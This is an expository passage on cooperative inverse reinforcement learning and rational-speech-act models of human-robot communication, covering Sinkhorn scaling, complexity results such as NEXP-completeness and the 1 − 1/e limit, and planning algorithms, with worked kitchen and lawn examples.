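G = H(U) + (α − 1) · I(M; U) − α · H(M)

H(U) measures how evenly the speaker uses her vocabulary overall, and H(M) depends only on the prior. I(M; U) is the mutual information between meanings and words, or how much a word reveals about what she means. Its coefficient is α − 1, so informative speech lowers G when α is below 1, raises it when α is above 1, and makes no difference when α is exactly 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that the best solution is to pick words at random when α is below 1 and to have a separate word for each meaning when α is above 1. This result holds when there are as many words as meanings, the meanings are equally likely, the words take the same effort to say, and every word fits every meaning at least slightly.

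The last condition matters a great deal. In the face game, a speaker cannot use "hat" for a face without one, however noisy she is, so her words always carry some information. With α = 0.5, the probability that "glasses" means the middle face still rises from 0.50, but it settles near 0.60 instead of approaching 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that earlier simulations did not show the fall in utility because they started with speakers who already chose words very randomly.

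### Rows, columns and Sinkhorn scaling

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, studied the teacher and learner equations with α = 1, adding a prior over which examples the teacher tends to use. If both priors are uniform, solving the equations means repeatedly dividing each row of a table by its sum and then each column by its sum, as in the face game. Mathematicians already knew this procedure as Sinkhorn scaling. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that it converges for any table of non-negative numbers in which no row or column is all zeros.

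Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extended the result to any priors that the two players share by scaling the rows and columns to match those priors instead of giving them all the same sum. They treated communication as optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of reshaping a pile of dirt with the least effort. In their version, the teacher moves the learner's beliefs, and an example carries a higher penalty the less probability the learner would give to the right concept after seeing it. Sinkhorn scaling finds the plan with the lowest penalty, with some allowance for randomness.

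Milli and Dragan's lawn gives a table small enough to follow all the way. A person may walk on the pavement whether the grass is forbidden or allowed, but on the grass only if it is allowed:

| | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on pavement | 1 | 1 |
| Walks on grass | 0 | 1 |

Dividing the pavement row by its sum gives a robot that, after seeing her on the pavement, thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the grass is forbidden. Dividing each column by its sum then gives a human who always keeps to the pavement if the grass is forbidden and does so only 1/3 of the time if it is allowed. Dividing the rows again raises the robot's belief to 3/4, and later rounds raise it to 5/6, 7/8 and so on towards 1. The robot's remaining doubt is therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on. In Milli and Dragan's recursion it was 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, because they start with a literal human and so divide the columns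 first. Both sequences tend to 0.

Suppose people sometimes walk on forbidden grass, so the 0 becomes 0.25. After a walk on the pavement, the robot's belief that the grass is forbidden changes as follows.

| Bottom-left entry | After 1 row step | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

The limit of 2/3 follows from the cross ratio, which is the product of the two entries on one diagonal divided by the product of the two on the other. Here it is (1 × 1) / (1 × 0.25) = 4. Dividing a row or column by a constant changes the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the cross ratio stays at 4. In the limit, every row and column sums to one, so the table has p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other. Then p²/(1 − p)² = 4, which gives p = 2/3.

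This also explains why the players' starting level of reasoning doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues point out that a teacher who imagines a literal learner and one who imagines a more sophisticated learner reach the same plan if they carry the recursion to its end, because all learners derived from the same table have the same cross ratios.

The two rows of the table above also converge at different speeds. With 0.25 in the corner, each round removes about 90 per cent of the remaining error. Wang and colleagues describe Sinkhorn scaling as having this "linear convergence", in which the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. With 0 in the corner, the doubt shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of rounds. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto note that convergence is slower when a table has positive entries that must shrink to zero in the limit. The lawn table has one such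 entry, a walk on the pavement when the grass is allowed. The face game has two, which is why it needed a hundred rounds.

Those slow tables can end in perfect communication. For tables with equal numbers of words and meanings, Yang and colleagues proved that the listener always ends up with the right meaning if and only if there is exactly one way to match every word with a different meaning that it fits. In the face game, "hat" has to go with the face wearing the hat, which leaves "glasses" for the middle face and "mustache" for the first. Entries that belong to no such matching don't affect the limit, so a program can find and delete them in advance. This leaves the face table with one word per face, and no further rounds are needed.

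### Stopping early and disagreeing slightly

One round of reasoning can be much less accurate than full recursion. In the face game, S<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>1</sub> agree on the right face 64 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent in the limit. In Wang and colleagues' example with number words, "two of the apples are red" is literally true even if three are red, so a literal listener can't tell whether "two" means exactly two. With up to three apples and uniform priors, one round of reasoning gets the number right half the time, while full recursion always does.

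They also looked at what happens when the players' tables differ slightly, as any two people's would. They proved that the limit is continuous, so the differences in the resulting plans shrink to zero as the differences in the priors and the table do. In simulations, they drew random 100-by-100 tables and changed 3 per cent of the entries in one player's copy. As the changes got larger, one-round reasoning lost more of its effectiveness than full recursion did, and full recursion's advantage grew with the size of the table.

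Continuity doesn't rule out steep changes, however. In the lawn example, suppose the human uses the table with 0 in the corner while the robot uses 0.01. The cross ratio of the robot's table is 100, so in the limit the robot is only 91 per cent sure that the grass is forbidden, instead of certain. After one round, it is 74.5 per cent sure instead of 75. Full recursion is more sensitive to the mismatch here, but the robot still gives the right answer a higher probability on average, 91 per cent against 74 per cent after one round.

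The players also become more vulnerable to disagreement as they become more decisive. Wang and colleagues control decisiveness by raising every entry of the starting table to the power λ before the scaling begins. (RSA's α applies at every speaker step instead, so the two models match only when both parameters are 1.) Suppose one player pairs two words with two meanings, thinking each word fits its own meaning 10 per cent better than the other, and her partner pairs them the opposite way. With λ = 1, their words convey almost nothing, and the listener is right about half the time. With λ = 40, each player follows their own pairing 98 per cent of the time, so the listener is wrong 96 per cent of the time.

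### What a single word leaves out

Wang and colleagues classify the CIRL models of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Fisac and colleagues as one-round approximations to Sinkhorn scaling. This captures the alternation between human and robot, but it overlooks how the human's goal differs from that of an RSA speaker. The speaker's utility is the logarithm of the listener's belief, which reduces her step to dividing columns. The human in a CIRL game cares about the reward instead, so her step doesn't reduce to that operation.

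Her actions are also useful in themselves. The basic RSA model gives each word a cost that is the same whatever the speaker means. In the kitchen, preparing tomatoes is a step towards soup but wastes a turn if she wants a sandwich, so its cost depends on her goal. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that costs of this kind can change the recursion substantially, and that the turning point may then fall below 1.

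The earlier example with α = 0.5 shows why. Suppose the two words are now actions, and choosing the wrong one for the goal lowers utility by one unit. Each speaker step still takes the square root of the odds, but then multiplies the result by e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65. The odds settle at e to 1, so the observer identifies the goal correctly 73 per cent of the time. With words alone, the same noise meant he could only guess. Because people act to achieve their goals, their actions remain informative even when they choose too noisily to teach well.

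One-shot models also leave out later turns. If the speaker in the face game had a second turn, she could say "glasses" and then "mustache", and even a literal listener would know which face she meant. In a CIRL game, the human can often clear up a misunderstanding on the next step, so an ambiguous action may do little harm early on but a great deal just before the robot does something irreversible. The robot's belief after one action is its prior for the next, so the value of a signal depends on everything that could follow it.

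*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) allows several rounds of teaching. The learner updates his belief after each example, and both players then repeat the Sinkhorn scaling with the new belief as the prior, but the examples change only that belief. Goodman and Frank list longer conversations among the open questions for RSA, along with how to compute its predictions when there are many meanings and words. Exact recursion is already intractable in the colour-description game that Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021) studied in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*. In a CIRL game, the table would need a row for every plan the human could follow, including how she would respond to each thing the robot might do.

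## What makes the mutual reasoning hard to compute?

Such a table would soon be too large to write down. In the kitchen, each player has four possible actions at every step. The human's plan for two steps consists of a first action and a response to each of the four things the robot might do, so there are 4 × 4<sup>4</sup> = 1,024 possible plans for each recipe. With three steps, there are about 4.4 trillion plans per recipe, and with four steps about 10<sup>51</sup>.

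The number of levels of reasoning plays no part in this count. Four different things can make a CIRL game hard to solve:

- the depth of the reasoning;
- the number of goals and actions;
- the length of the game, which planners call the horizon;
- the need to coordinate with a partner when the two have not agreed on their policies beforehand.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good on its own takes one decision per ingredient. Finding the best combination can mean imagining every possible salad. With 30 ingredients, there are over a billion possible salads, and imagining one per second would take 34 years.

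The results below place problems in three classes:

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

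NEXP contains PSPACE, which contains NP. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it, but NEXP-complete problems provably have none.

### Depth costs little by itself

In the face game, each round of reasoning divides each of the table's nine entries twice, so a hundred rounds take about 1,800 divisions. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the number of divisions. A table with a thousand words and a thousand meanings needs two million divisions per round, which is still very little work for a computer.

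Deep recursion is hard to compute only when each round is. In a long CIRL game, computing a robot's best response to a fixed human policy means solving a POMDP, and going from R0 to R1 means solving another. More rounds multiply the computation, but most of the difficulty is in solving even one POMDP.

Cognitive scientists have often suspected that depth itself makes social reasoning intractable. This suspicion led van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, to investigate where the difficulty lies. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Dynamic epistemic logic represents what each person considers possible as a set of possible worlds and updates that set after every event.

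The problem is to decide whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true after a series of updates to an initial situation. In a classic example, Sally leaves the room and Anne may move her marble from a basket to a box. "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" has depth one, and "Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" has depth two.

The general problem is PSPACE-complete. It is already NP-hard for statements of depth one about a single person, so keeping the statements shallow does not make it tractable. It becomes tractable when there are few updates and each has few possible events. An algorithm can then build the full set of possible worlds and check the statement against it. The check takes polynomial time in the size of that set, even for deeply nested statements. But an update with two possible events can double the set, so 30 such updates can make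 it a billion times larger.

Van de Pol and colleagues found no case in which limiting the depth of nesting turned an intractable problem into a tractable one, though they left two combinations of limits unresolved. Several studies have found that people do markedly worse from about the fourth level of nesting. Limited working memory could explain that decline even if the reasoning is not computationally intractable.

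This logic has no probabilities and its agents do not choose actions, so the result does not transfer directly to CIRL. The growth in possible worlds also does not arise in CIRL. The human and the robot see the same events, so the robot's belief is always a list of |Θ| probabilities, however long they play. Choosing the policies is the hard part of CIRL.

### A coordinator who ends the regress

A CIRL game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents with different information plan for a common reward. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete. An agent planning alone can summarise everything it has seen in one belief about the world, but each agent in a Dec-POMDP has to allow for everything its partners might have seen and might therefore be doing. General algorithms take doubly exponential time, matching the growth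 in the number of plans in the kitchen example.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that CIRL games avoid the worst of this difficulty. They used a method from Ashutosh Nayyar and colleagues that replaces the players with a fictitious coordinator. The coordinator sees only what every player sees. At each step, it gives each player a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information the player might have, which the player then follows.

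In a CIRL game, the human's only private information is θ, so her rule assigns an action to each goal. The robot has no private information, so its rule is a single action. In the kitchen, the coordinator might tell the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and tell the robot to prepare meat. When the human then prepares tomatoes, the coordinator learns that she wants soup. If it had told her to prepare bread in either case, her action would have revealed nothing about her goal.

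The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see θ, so it faces an ordinary POMDP (Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper). Its hidden state combines the world state with the goal θ, giving |S| × |Θ| possibilities. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player had privately observed, and that record grows at every step. In CIRL, θ is the only private information, and it never changes. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, not on the rest of the game's history.

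In theory, this removes the regress, because neither the human nor the robot has to guess the other's reasoning. The coordinator sets the rule for what the human does given each goal, so it can work out what each action would reveal about the goal under each possible rule. It then picks the rule with the highest expected reward.

But a real person and robot have no coordinator, so they would have to agree on every rule in advance and trust each other to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish computing the best pair of policies from solving a CIRL game, because a real robot would also have to handle uncertainty about its partner's strategy.

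The coordinator's problem also remains hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. A planner has to know what to do under every belief it might reach, and beliefs vary continuously. A belief over two goals is one number between 0 and 1, while a belief over ten goals takes nine numbers. The POMDPs that come from CIRL games could in principle be easier than general POMDPs, since only θ is hidden.

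### Counting the coordinator's choices

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small but makes the number of choices very large. The coordinator gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal. With |A<sup>H</sup>| actions and |Θ| goals, there are |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> such rules. The coordinator also picks one of the robot's |A<sup>R</sup>| actions, so it has |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> × |A<sup>R</sup>| choices at every step.

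| Goals | Rules with 3 human actions | Rules with 5 human actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 3 | 27 | 125 |
| 5 | 243 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 95 trillion |

Malik and colleagues ran exact value iteration, a standard POMDP method that works backwards from the end of the game, on a kitchen with only two ingredients. Each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has 27 choices per step, and the program took 4.4 seconds. With three recipes, it has 81 choices, and the program took 395 seconds. With four, it has 243 choices, and the program ran out of memory after using 16 gigabytes.

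The time rises faster than the number of choices because value iteration builds whole plans. A two-step plan has one choice for now and one for each of the three things the human might do. With 27 choices there are 27<sup>4</sup>, or about 530,000, such plans before the program discards any. With 81 choices there are 43 million, and with 243 there are 3.5 billion.

Malik and colleagues also avoided listing the human's rules by computing her best action for each goal once the robot's plan is fixed. This removes the exponent |Θ|, but the number of robot plans still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. Suppose the human acts once and the robot responds once, with five actions each and ten goals. The human has 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 policies and the robot has 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125, since its policy assigns a response to each of her actions. For each robot policy, we can find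 her best policy by trying all five actions for each goal. That still leaves 3,125 robot policies to search, and with 20 actions each there would be about 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Few signals and many goals

A cleverer algorithm might search those robot policies without trying them all, but the 63 per cent limit that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved applies to what any efficient algorithm can guarantee. Their proof works even for a one-round game without deep reasoning, in which the human sees θ and acts, then the robot sees her action and responds.

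Suppose the human wants one of six dishes, all equally likely, and can signal to the robot only by ringing a bell once or twice. The robot then brings one of three trays. Tray A has the ingredients for dishes 1, 2 and 3, tray B for dishes 4, 5 and 6, and tray C for dishes 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both players receive a reward of 1 if the tray has the ingredients for the dish the human wants, and 0 otherwise.

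With two signals, the robot will use at most two different trays. If it brings A after one ring and B after two, the human can always get a suitable tray. But a planner that starts with the tray that suits the most dishes will pick C, which suits four. Adding A or B then covers only one more dish, so the players succeed five times in six.

In general, k human actions can trigger at most k different responses, and those responses have to serve all the goals. Choosing them is the maximum coverage problem of picking k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Three trays and two signals give only three pairs to compare, but 100 trays and ten signals give about 17 trillion combinations.

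Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that any maximum coverage problem can be turned into a game of this kind. The elements become goals, the sets become robot actions, and the human gets k actions that serve only as signals. In 1998, Uriel Feige had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which some k sets cover every element from problems in which no k sets cover more than slightly over 1 − 1/e of the elements, or about 63 per cent. An algorithm that always found a policy earning more than 63 per cent of the best possible reward could make that distinction, so finding such policies is also NP-hard. The resulting game is also a very short CIRL game, so CIRL games are hard in the worst case even when the horizon is short.

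The figure of 63 per cent comes from the simple method of always adding the response that serves the most new goals. Suppose some k responses could serve every goal. Together they could serve all the goals still unserved at any point, so at least one of them would serve at least 1/k of those goals. The method therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the unserved goals after each pick, and at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of all the goals after k picks. This limit is 25 per cent for k = 2 and 35 per cent for k = 10, and it approaches 1/e, or 37 per cent, as k grows. Feige's result means that no efficient method can guarantee a better result for every k.

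This game is hard because the human has fewer signals than goals. If the bell could ring six different ways, each dish could have its own signal and the robot would just bring a suitable tray. Having more signals therefore makes the problem easier for both the human and the robot, at least when signaling doesn't reduce the reward. When her actions also affect the reward, some of them may reduce it too much to be worth using as signals.

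### Learning to agree

The coordination problem remains even if the players can compute everything they need. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied it by having the human and the robot play the one-step game for T rounds, with a goal that may change every round. Nature fixes the sequence of goals in advance, and the players learn as they play.

They measured success by regret, which is 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all T rounds, minus what the players actually earned. Their polynomial-time algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. By this measure, their limit means that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can use a fraction above 1 − 1/e and still have regret that grows at a rate clearly below T and only polynomially with the size of the game. RP contains the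 yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve if it may sometimes miss a "yes", and few researchers expect it to equal NP.

The human and the robot run separate algorithms. The human simulates a central planner that picks policies for both of them, based on the goals she has had so far, and then follows the one it picks for her. The robot doesn't model her. For each action she can take, it runs a separate learning program that tries responses and favours the ones that have recently produced the most reward.

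Whenever the human changes her policy, the meaning of her actions changes and the robot has to relearn it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made the two algorithms work together by designing her planner to change its advice rarely and choosing a learning method for the robot that recovers quickly after a change. They proved that the players' total regret is at most the sum of the planner's own regret, the regret incurred while the robot relearns, and a small term for the chance that the planner changes its advice unusually often.

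Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game, regret grows as T<sup>3/4</sup>. It grows only as T<sup>1/2</sup> if the players agree beforehand on a codebook that assigns a robot policy to each sequence of human actions. When the human changes her policy, she uses a few rounds to signal the robot's new one. If each player has five actions, a sequence of five human actions can identify any of the robot's 3,125 policies.

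This small amount of prior agreement helps a great deal. To cut the average shortfall to a tenth, the players need 10,000 times as many rounds without the codebook but only 100 times as many with it. The bound on regret guarantees nothing until it falls below T. For five actions each, ignoring constants and logarithms, that takes about 450,000 rounds without the codebook and about 2,500 with it. Real learning could be much faster, since these are worst-case upper bounds. The rate with the codebook is the best possible up to logarithms, and whether players can match it without one is an open question.

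Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, this one sees the reward after each round, so it can learn by trial and error what each of the human's actions means, without reasoning about why she chose it. The human has to run an optimization algorithm that no person would carry out by hand. The result therefore proves that two separate learners can reach the 63 per cent mark, but not that a person and a robot will.

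More computing power doesn't always help with coordination. Suppose there are three goals, the human has two actions that serve only as signals, and the robot must name the goal. An adversary who chooses each goal based on the players' past behavior can always pick one that they will communicate correctly at most half the time. Yet the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would be right at least two thirds of the time. The players therefore score at least a sixth of a point per round less than that pair, however long they play and whatever algorithms they use. To avoid this, they would need to vary their policies unpredictably while keeping them matched, which they cannot do if they randomize separately.

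All these results cover separate rounds in which the goal may change each time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to learn in a long game with a fixed goal, which is the case the original CIRL model describes.

### Hard problems that people seem to solve

Similar hardness results exist for communication between people. *Intentional communication* (2011) models a sender who has both practical goals and a message to convey, such as a driver who alerts another driver that his lights are off while still driving safely. The human in a CIRL game is in much the same position. The receiver tries to infer the message from the sender's actions, and the sender looks for actions that both achieve her practical goals and lead him to the right message.

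Both problems are NP-hard. The receiver's problem is hard even though he only inverts a model of how goals lead to actions, much as R0 does, so the difficulty is already present at the lowest level of reasoning. His problem becomes tractable if the sender has few practical goals and either she has few things to convey or her most likely message is much more probable than the alternatives. A clear message alone is not enough, because the receiver has to weigh it against every combination of practical goals she might have, and 20 possible goals make over a million combinations.

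The sender's sequence of actions must also be short, so that she can go through every possible sequence and work out how the receiver would interpret it. With four possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps but over a billion of 15. These results assume that both people can see every relevant event and already know which facts matter. Working out which facts matter may also take a lot of computation.

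In *Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication* (2022), van de Braak, de Haan and colleagues found the same problem in models of how people learn what a speaker means by a word. In their example, a friend asks for the dragonfruit and then explains that it is the pink one. The listener has to decide whether all dragonfruits are pink or just this one, and whether shape matters more than colour. The number of possible conclusions grows exponentially with the number of features.

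People nevertheless manage such conversations every day, so either they don't solve these problems exactly or the cases they meet are easier than the general problem. NP-hardness means only that no fast algorithm gets every case right, assuming that P and NP differ. A problem can be NP-hard even if few of its cases are hard and nobody ever meets one. Van de Pol and colleagues give the example of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the task is to find a short route through a set of cities. It is NP-hard, but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside it.

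CIRL games may have helpful structure of this kind. In a kitchen, most of the possible rules are absurd, and many recipes start with the same steps. Likewise, the 63 per cent limit applies to what an algorithm can guarantee for every game, and the simple method reached 83 per cent with the trays. But a designer who relies on such structure has to show that the task has it, because the general theorems do not establish that.

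Some researchers have argued that taking another person's perspective is too demanding for everyday conversation, and that people rely on simple rules instead, such as speaking slowly to anyone with a foreign accent. Blokpoel, van Kesteren and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Recipient design in human communication*, with 23 pairs of players on a three-by-three board. Only the sender knew where both players' tokens had to end up. She had five seconds to show the receiver where to go by moving her own token, which had to finish on its own target.

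Senders usually paused on the receiver's target square, and often wiggled their token back and forth to show which way the receiver's token should point. Blokpoel and colleagues looked at how senders changed their signals after the receiver made a mistake, and whether the change depended on the kind of mistake. The adjustments were too specific for simple rules to explain, but perspective taking explained them well. The researchers concluded that people have some efficient way of taking a partner's beliefs into account. However, the game had only nine squares and at most four orientations, so the receiver's token had no more than 36 possible targets, few enough for a player to consider one by one.

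## Can the whole loop be solved at once?

A planner can search directly for a pair of policies that are already responses to each other, so that further reasoning would change nothing, instead of working up from H0 to R0, H1 and R1. Fisac and colleagues did this for CIRL in 2017, and Malik and colleagues found a much faster method in 2018. Both methods work backwards from the end of the game, when the robot has nothing left to learn. Both also produce a policy for the human, and the robot's policy is only sure to work if she follows hers.

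### Four equations in a circle

Fisac and colleagues call their solution a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Its central quantity is Q(s, b, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ), the total reward the pair can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b, the players now take actions a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup>, and the goal is θ. The human sees the robot's action before she chooses her own. Four equations define the solution:

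- Human: π<sup>H</sup>(a<sup>H</sup> | s, b, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ))
- Belief: b′(θ) ∝ π<sup>H</sup>(a<sup>H</sup> | s, b, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) · b(θ)
- Robot: π<sup>R</sup>(s, b) is the a<sup>R</sup> that maximizes the sum, over all θ and a<sup>H</sup>, of b(θ) · π<sup>H</sup>(a<sup>H</sup> | s, b, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) · Q(s, b, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)
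- Value: Q(s, b, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) = r(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a<sup>H</sup>′, a<sup>R</sup>′; θ)]

The first equation is the Boltzmann rule. Because Q includes everything that happens after the robot updates its belief, the human favours actions that lead the robot to useful conclusions. The second is Bayes' rule, with the human's choice probabilities as the likelihood. In the third, the robot picks the action with the highest expected value under its current belief. The fourth adds the reward for this step to the discounted value of the next one, where the state is s′, the belief is b′ and both players follow the same rules.

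The value depends on the new belief, the new belief depends on the human's choice probabilities, and those depend on the value. An ordinary POMDP doesn't have this circular dependence, because the rule for updating the belief after each observation is given in advance. Here the planner has to find the updating rule and the values together.

Working backwards makes this manageable because it splits one circular problem spanning the whole game into many small ones, each confined to a single step. At the last step there is no future, so Q is just the reward and there is no circularity. The planner computes both players' choices for every state and for a grid of possible beliefs. One step earlier, it can look up the value of each new belief, but it still has to work out which belief each human action leads to. For each state, belief and robot action, it must find choice probabilities that imply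 new beliefs whose values lead back to the same probabilities. It then moves back another step.

Fisac and colleagues mention a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Suppose she is equally likely to want either, success earns a reward of 1, and β = 5. The planner might start by assuming that she presses the matching button 60 per cent of the time. After a blue press, the robot would be 60 per cent sure that she wants the blue object and would fetch it. Pressing the matching button therefore earns her 1 and pressing the other earns 0, so by the Boltzmann rule she presses the matching one 99.3 per cent of the time. This makes the robot surer, but it still fetches the same object, so another round gives 99.3 per cent again and the planner has reached a fixed point.

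### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tested the equilibrium in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that uses IRL does not infer from this that she wants soup. The equilibrium robot, seeing the same action, takes into account that a human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it changes its mind and they finish the soup.

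With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, the pair prepared the right meal with these probabilities:

| Human | IRL | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Perfectly rational | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The advantage almost vanishes at β = 1 because the human is then too erratic. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so the odds that she chooses an action certain to succeed over one certain to fail are only about 2.7 (e) to 1. At β = 5 the odds are about 148 to 1. A human with β = 1 will often spoil the meal herself, even if the robot knows what she wants.

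These figures compare two teams that differ in both the robot and the human. The IRL column pairs a literal robot with a human who ignores what the robot will learn, while the equilibrium column pairs a pragmatic robot with a human who teaches it. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gain would come from the pragmatic robot alone.

### Dropping the human's other rules

The method of Fisac and colleagues needs a grid of beliefs, which quickly becomes too large to handle as the number of goals grows. The coordinator's POMDP, described earlier, avoids the grid, but solving it means considering every rule that assigns the human an action for each goal. Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner can skip nearly all of those rules. The human knows everything the robot knows, and θ as well, so once the robot's plan is fixed, the planner can calculate her best action for each goal.

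A plan σ consists of the robot's action now, a<sup>R</sup>, and a follow-up plan v(a<sup>H</sup>) for each action the human might take. Let α<sub>σ</sub>(s, θ) be the value of following σ from state s when the goal is θ. Since the planner works backwards, it already has these values for all the follow-up plans. The future value of each human action is then

Q<sup>H</sup>(s, θ, a<sup>H</sup>) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s′ | s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>) · α<sub>v(a<sup>H</sup>)</sub>(s′, θ)

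and the value of the whole plan is

α<sub>σ</sub>(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max<sub>a<sup>H</sup></sub> Q<sup>H</sup>(s, θ, a<sup>H</sup>)

This is the modified Bellman update. The standard version would calculate a separate set of values for each of the human's rules, using the action the rule prescribes instead of the maximum. But taking the maximum separately for each goal θ already gives the best possible rule. No other rule does better for any goal, so none can have a higher average under any belief, and the planner can ignore the others without losing the optimal solution.

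The circular reasoning is also gone, because a plan specifies what the robot will do after each human action, and that is all the human needs to know to choose well. The planner uses the belief only to compare finished plans, by averaging α<sub>σ</sub> over the possible goals.

In the kitchen example from Malik and colleagues, a sandwich takes two bread and one meat, and a soup takes one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. With two steps left and nothing ready, one possible plan is for the robot to prepare meat first, then tomatoes if the human prepared tomatoes, or bread if she did anything else. Ignoring the discount, her first action has the following values if she also chooses the best second action.

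| Her first action | Robot's second action | Value if she wants soup | Value if she wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Bread | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Bread | 0 | 1 |

The largest number in each of the last two columns is 1, so this plan always succeeds. The planner computes this from eight numbers, without trying all 16 rules that assign one of four actions to each recipe. In general, the number of choices per step falls from |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> × |A<sup>R</sup>| to |A<sup>R</sup>|, a reduction by a factor of |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup>. With four actions and ten recipes, that factor is over a million.

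The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. Any model of human choice, including the Boltzmann rule, works if it depends only on the values Q<sup>H</sup>.

Malik and colleagues ran exact value iteration with the modified update on the two-ingredient games that had exhausted the standard method's memory at four recipes:

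| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding a third ingredient was harder for both. The standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

### The horizon still explodes

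The modified update does nothing about the number of robot plans. A plan for t steps contains an action for now and a plan for the other t − 1 steps after each thing the human might do. If N<sub>t</sub> is the number of such plans, then

N<sub>t</sub> = |A<sup>R</sup>| × (N<sub>t−1</sub>)<sup>|A<sup>H</sup>|</sup>

If the human and robot have three actions each, removing the human's rules leaves 3 plans for one step, 81 for two, about 1.6 million for three and 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> for four. With two recipes, the standard method already has 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> plans for three steps, so removing the rules allows roughly one more step of planning. Value iteration keeps the actual numbers lower by discarding plans that are never the best under any belief, but it has to generate them first. An extra ingredient increases the number of plans more than an extra recipe does because it enlarges |A<sup>H</sup>|,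 which is the exponent.

For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the update into approximate POMDP solvers. One of these, point-based value iteration, keeps only the plans that are best for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour, the standard version found the best possible solution with three or four ingredients but nothing of value with five, while the modified version still found the best solution with seven. They also tested a modified tree-search solver on a simulated Mars rover that collects rocks whose scientific value only the human knows. It could plan for two moves by each player per turn within two hours, while the standard version ran out of memory as soon as the robot had more than one.

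This is a large improvement for small problems. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still considered such planning intractable for a robot that has to decide while it works, and proposed a one-round method for some games instead.

### Waiting for a sandwich

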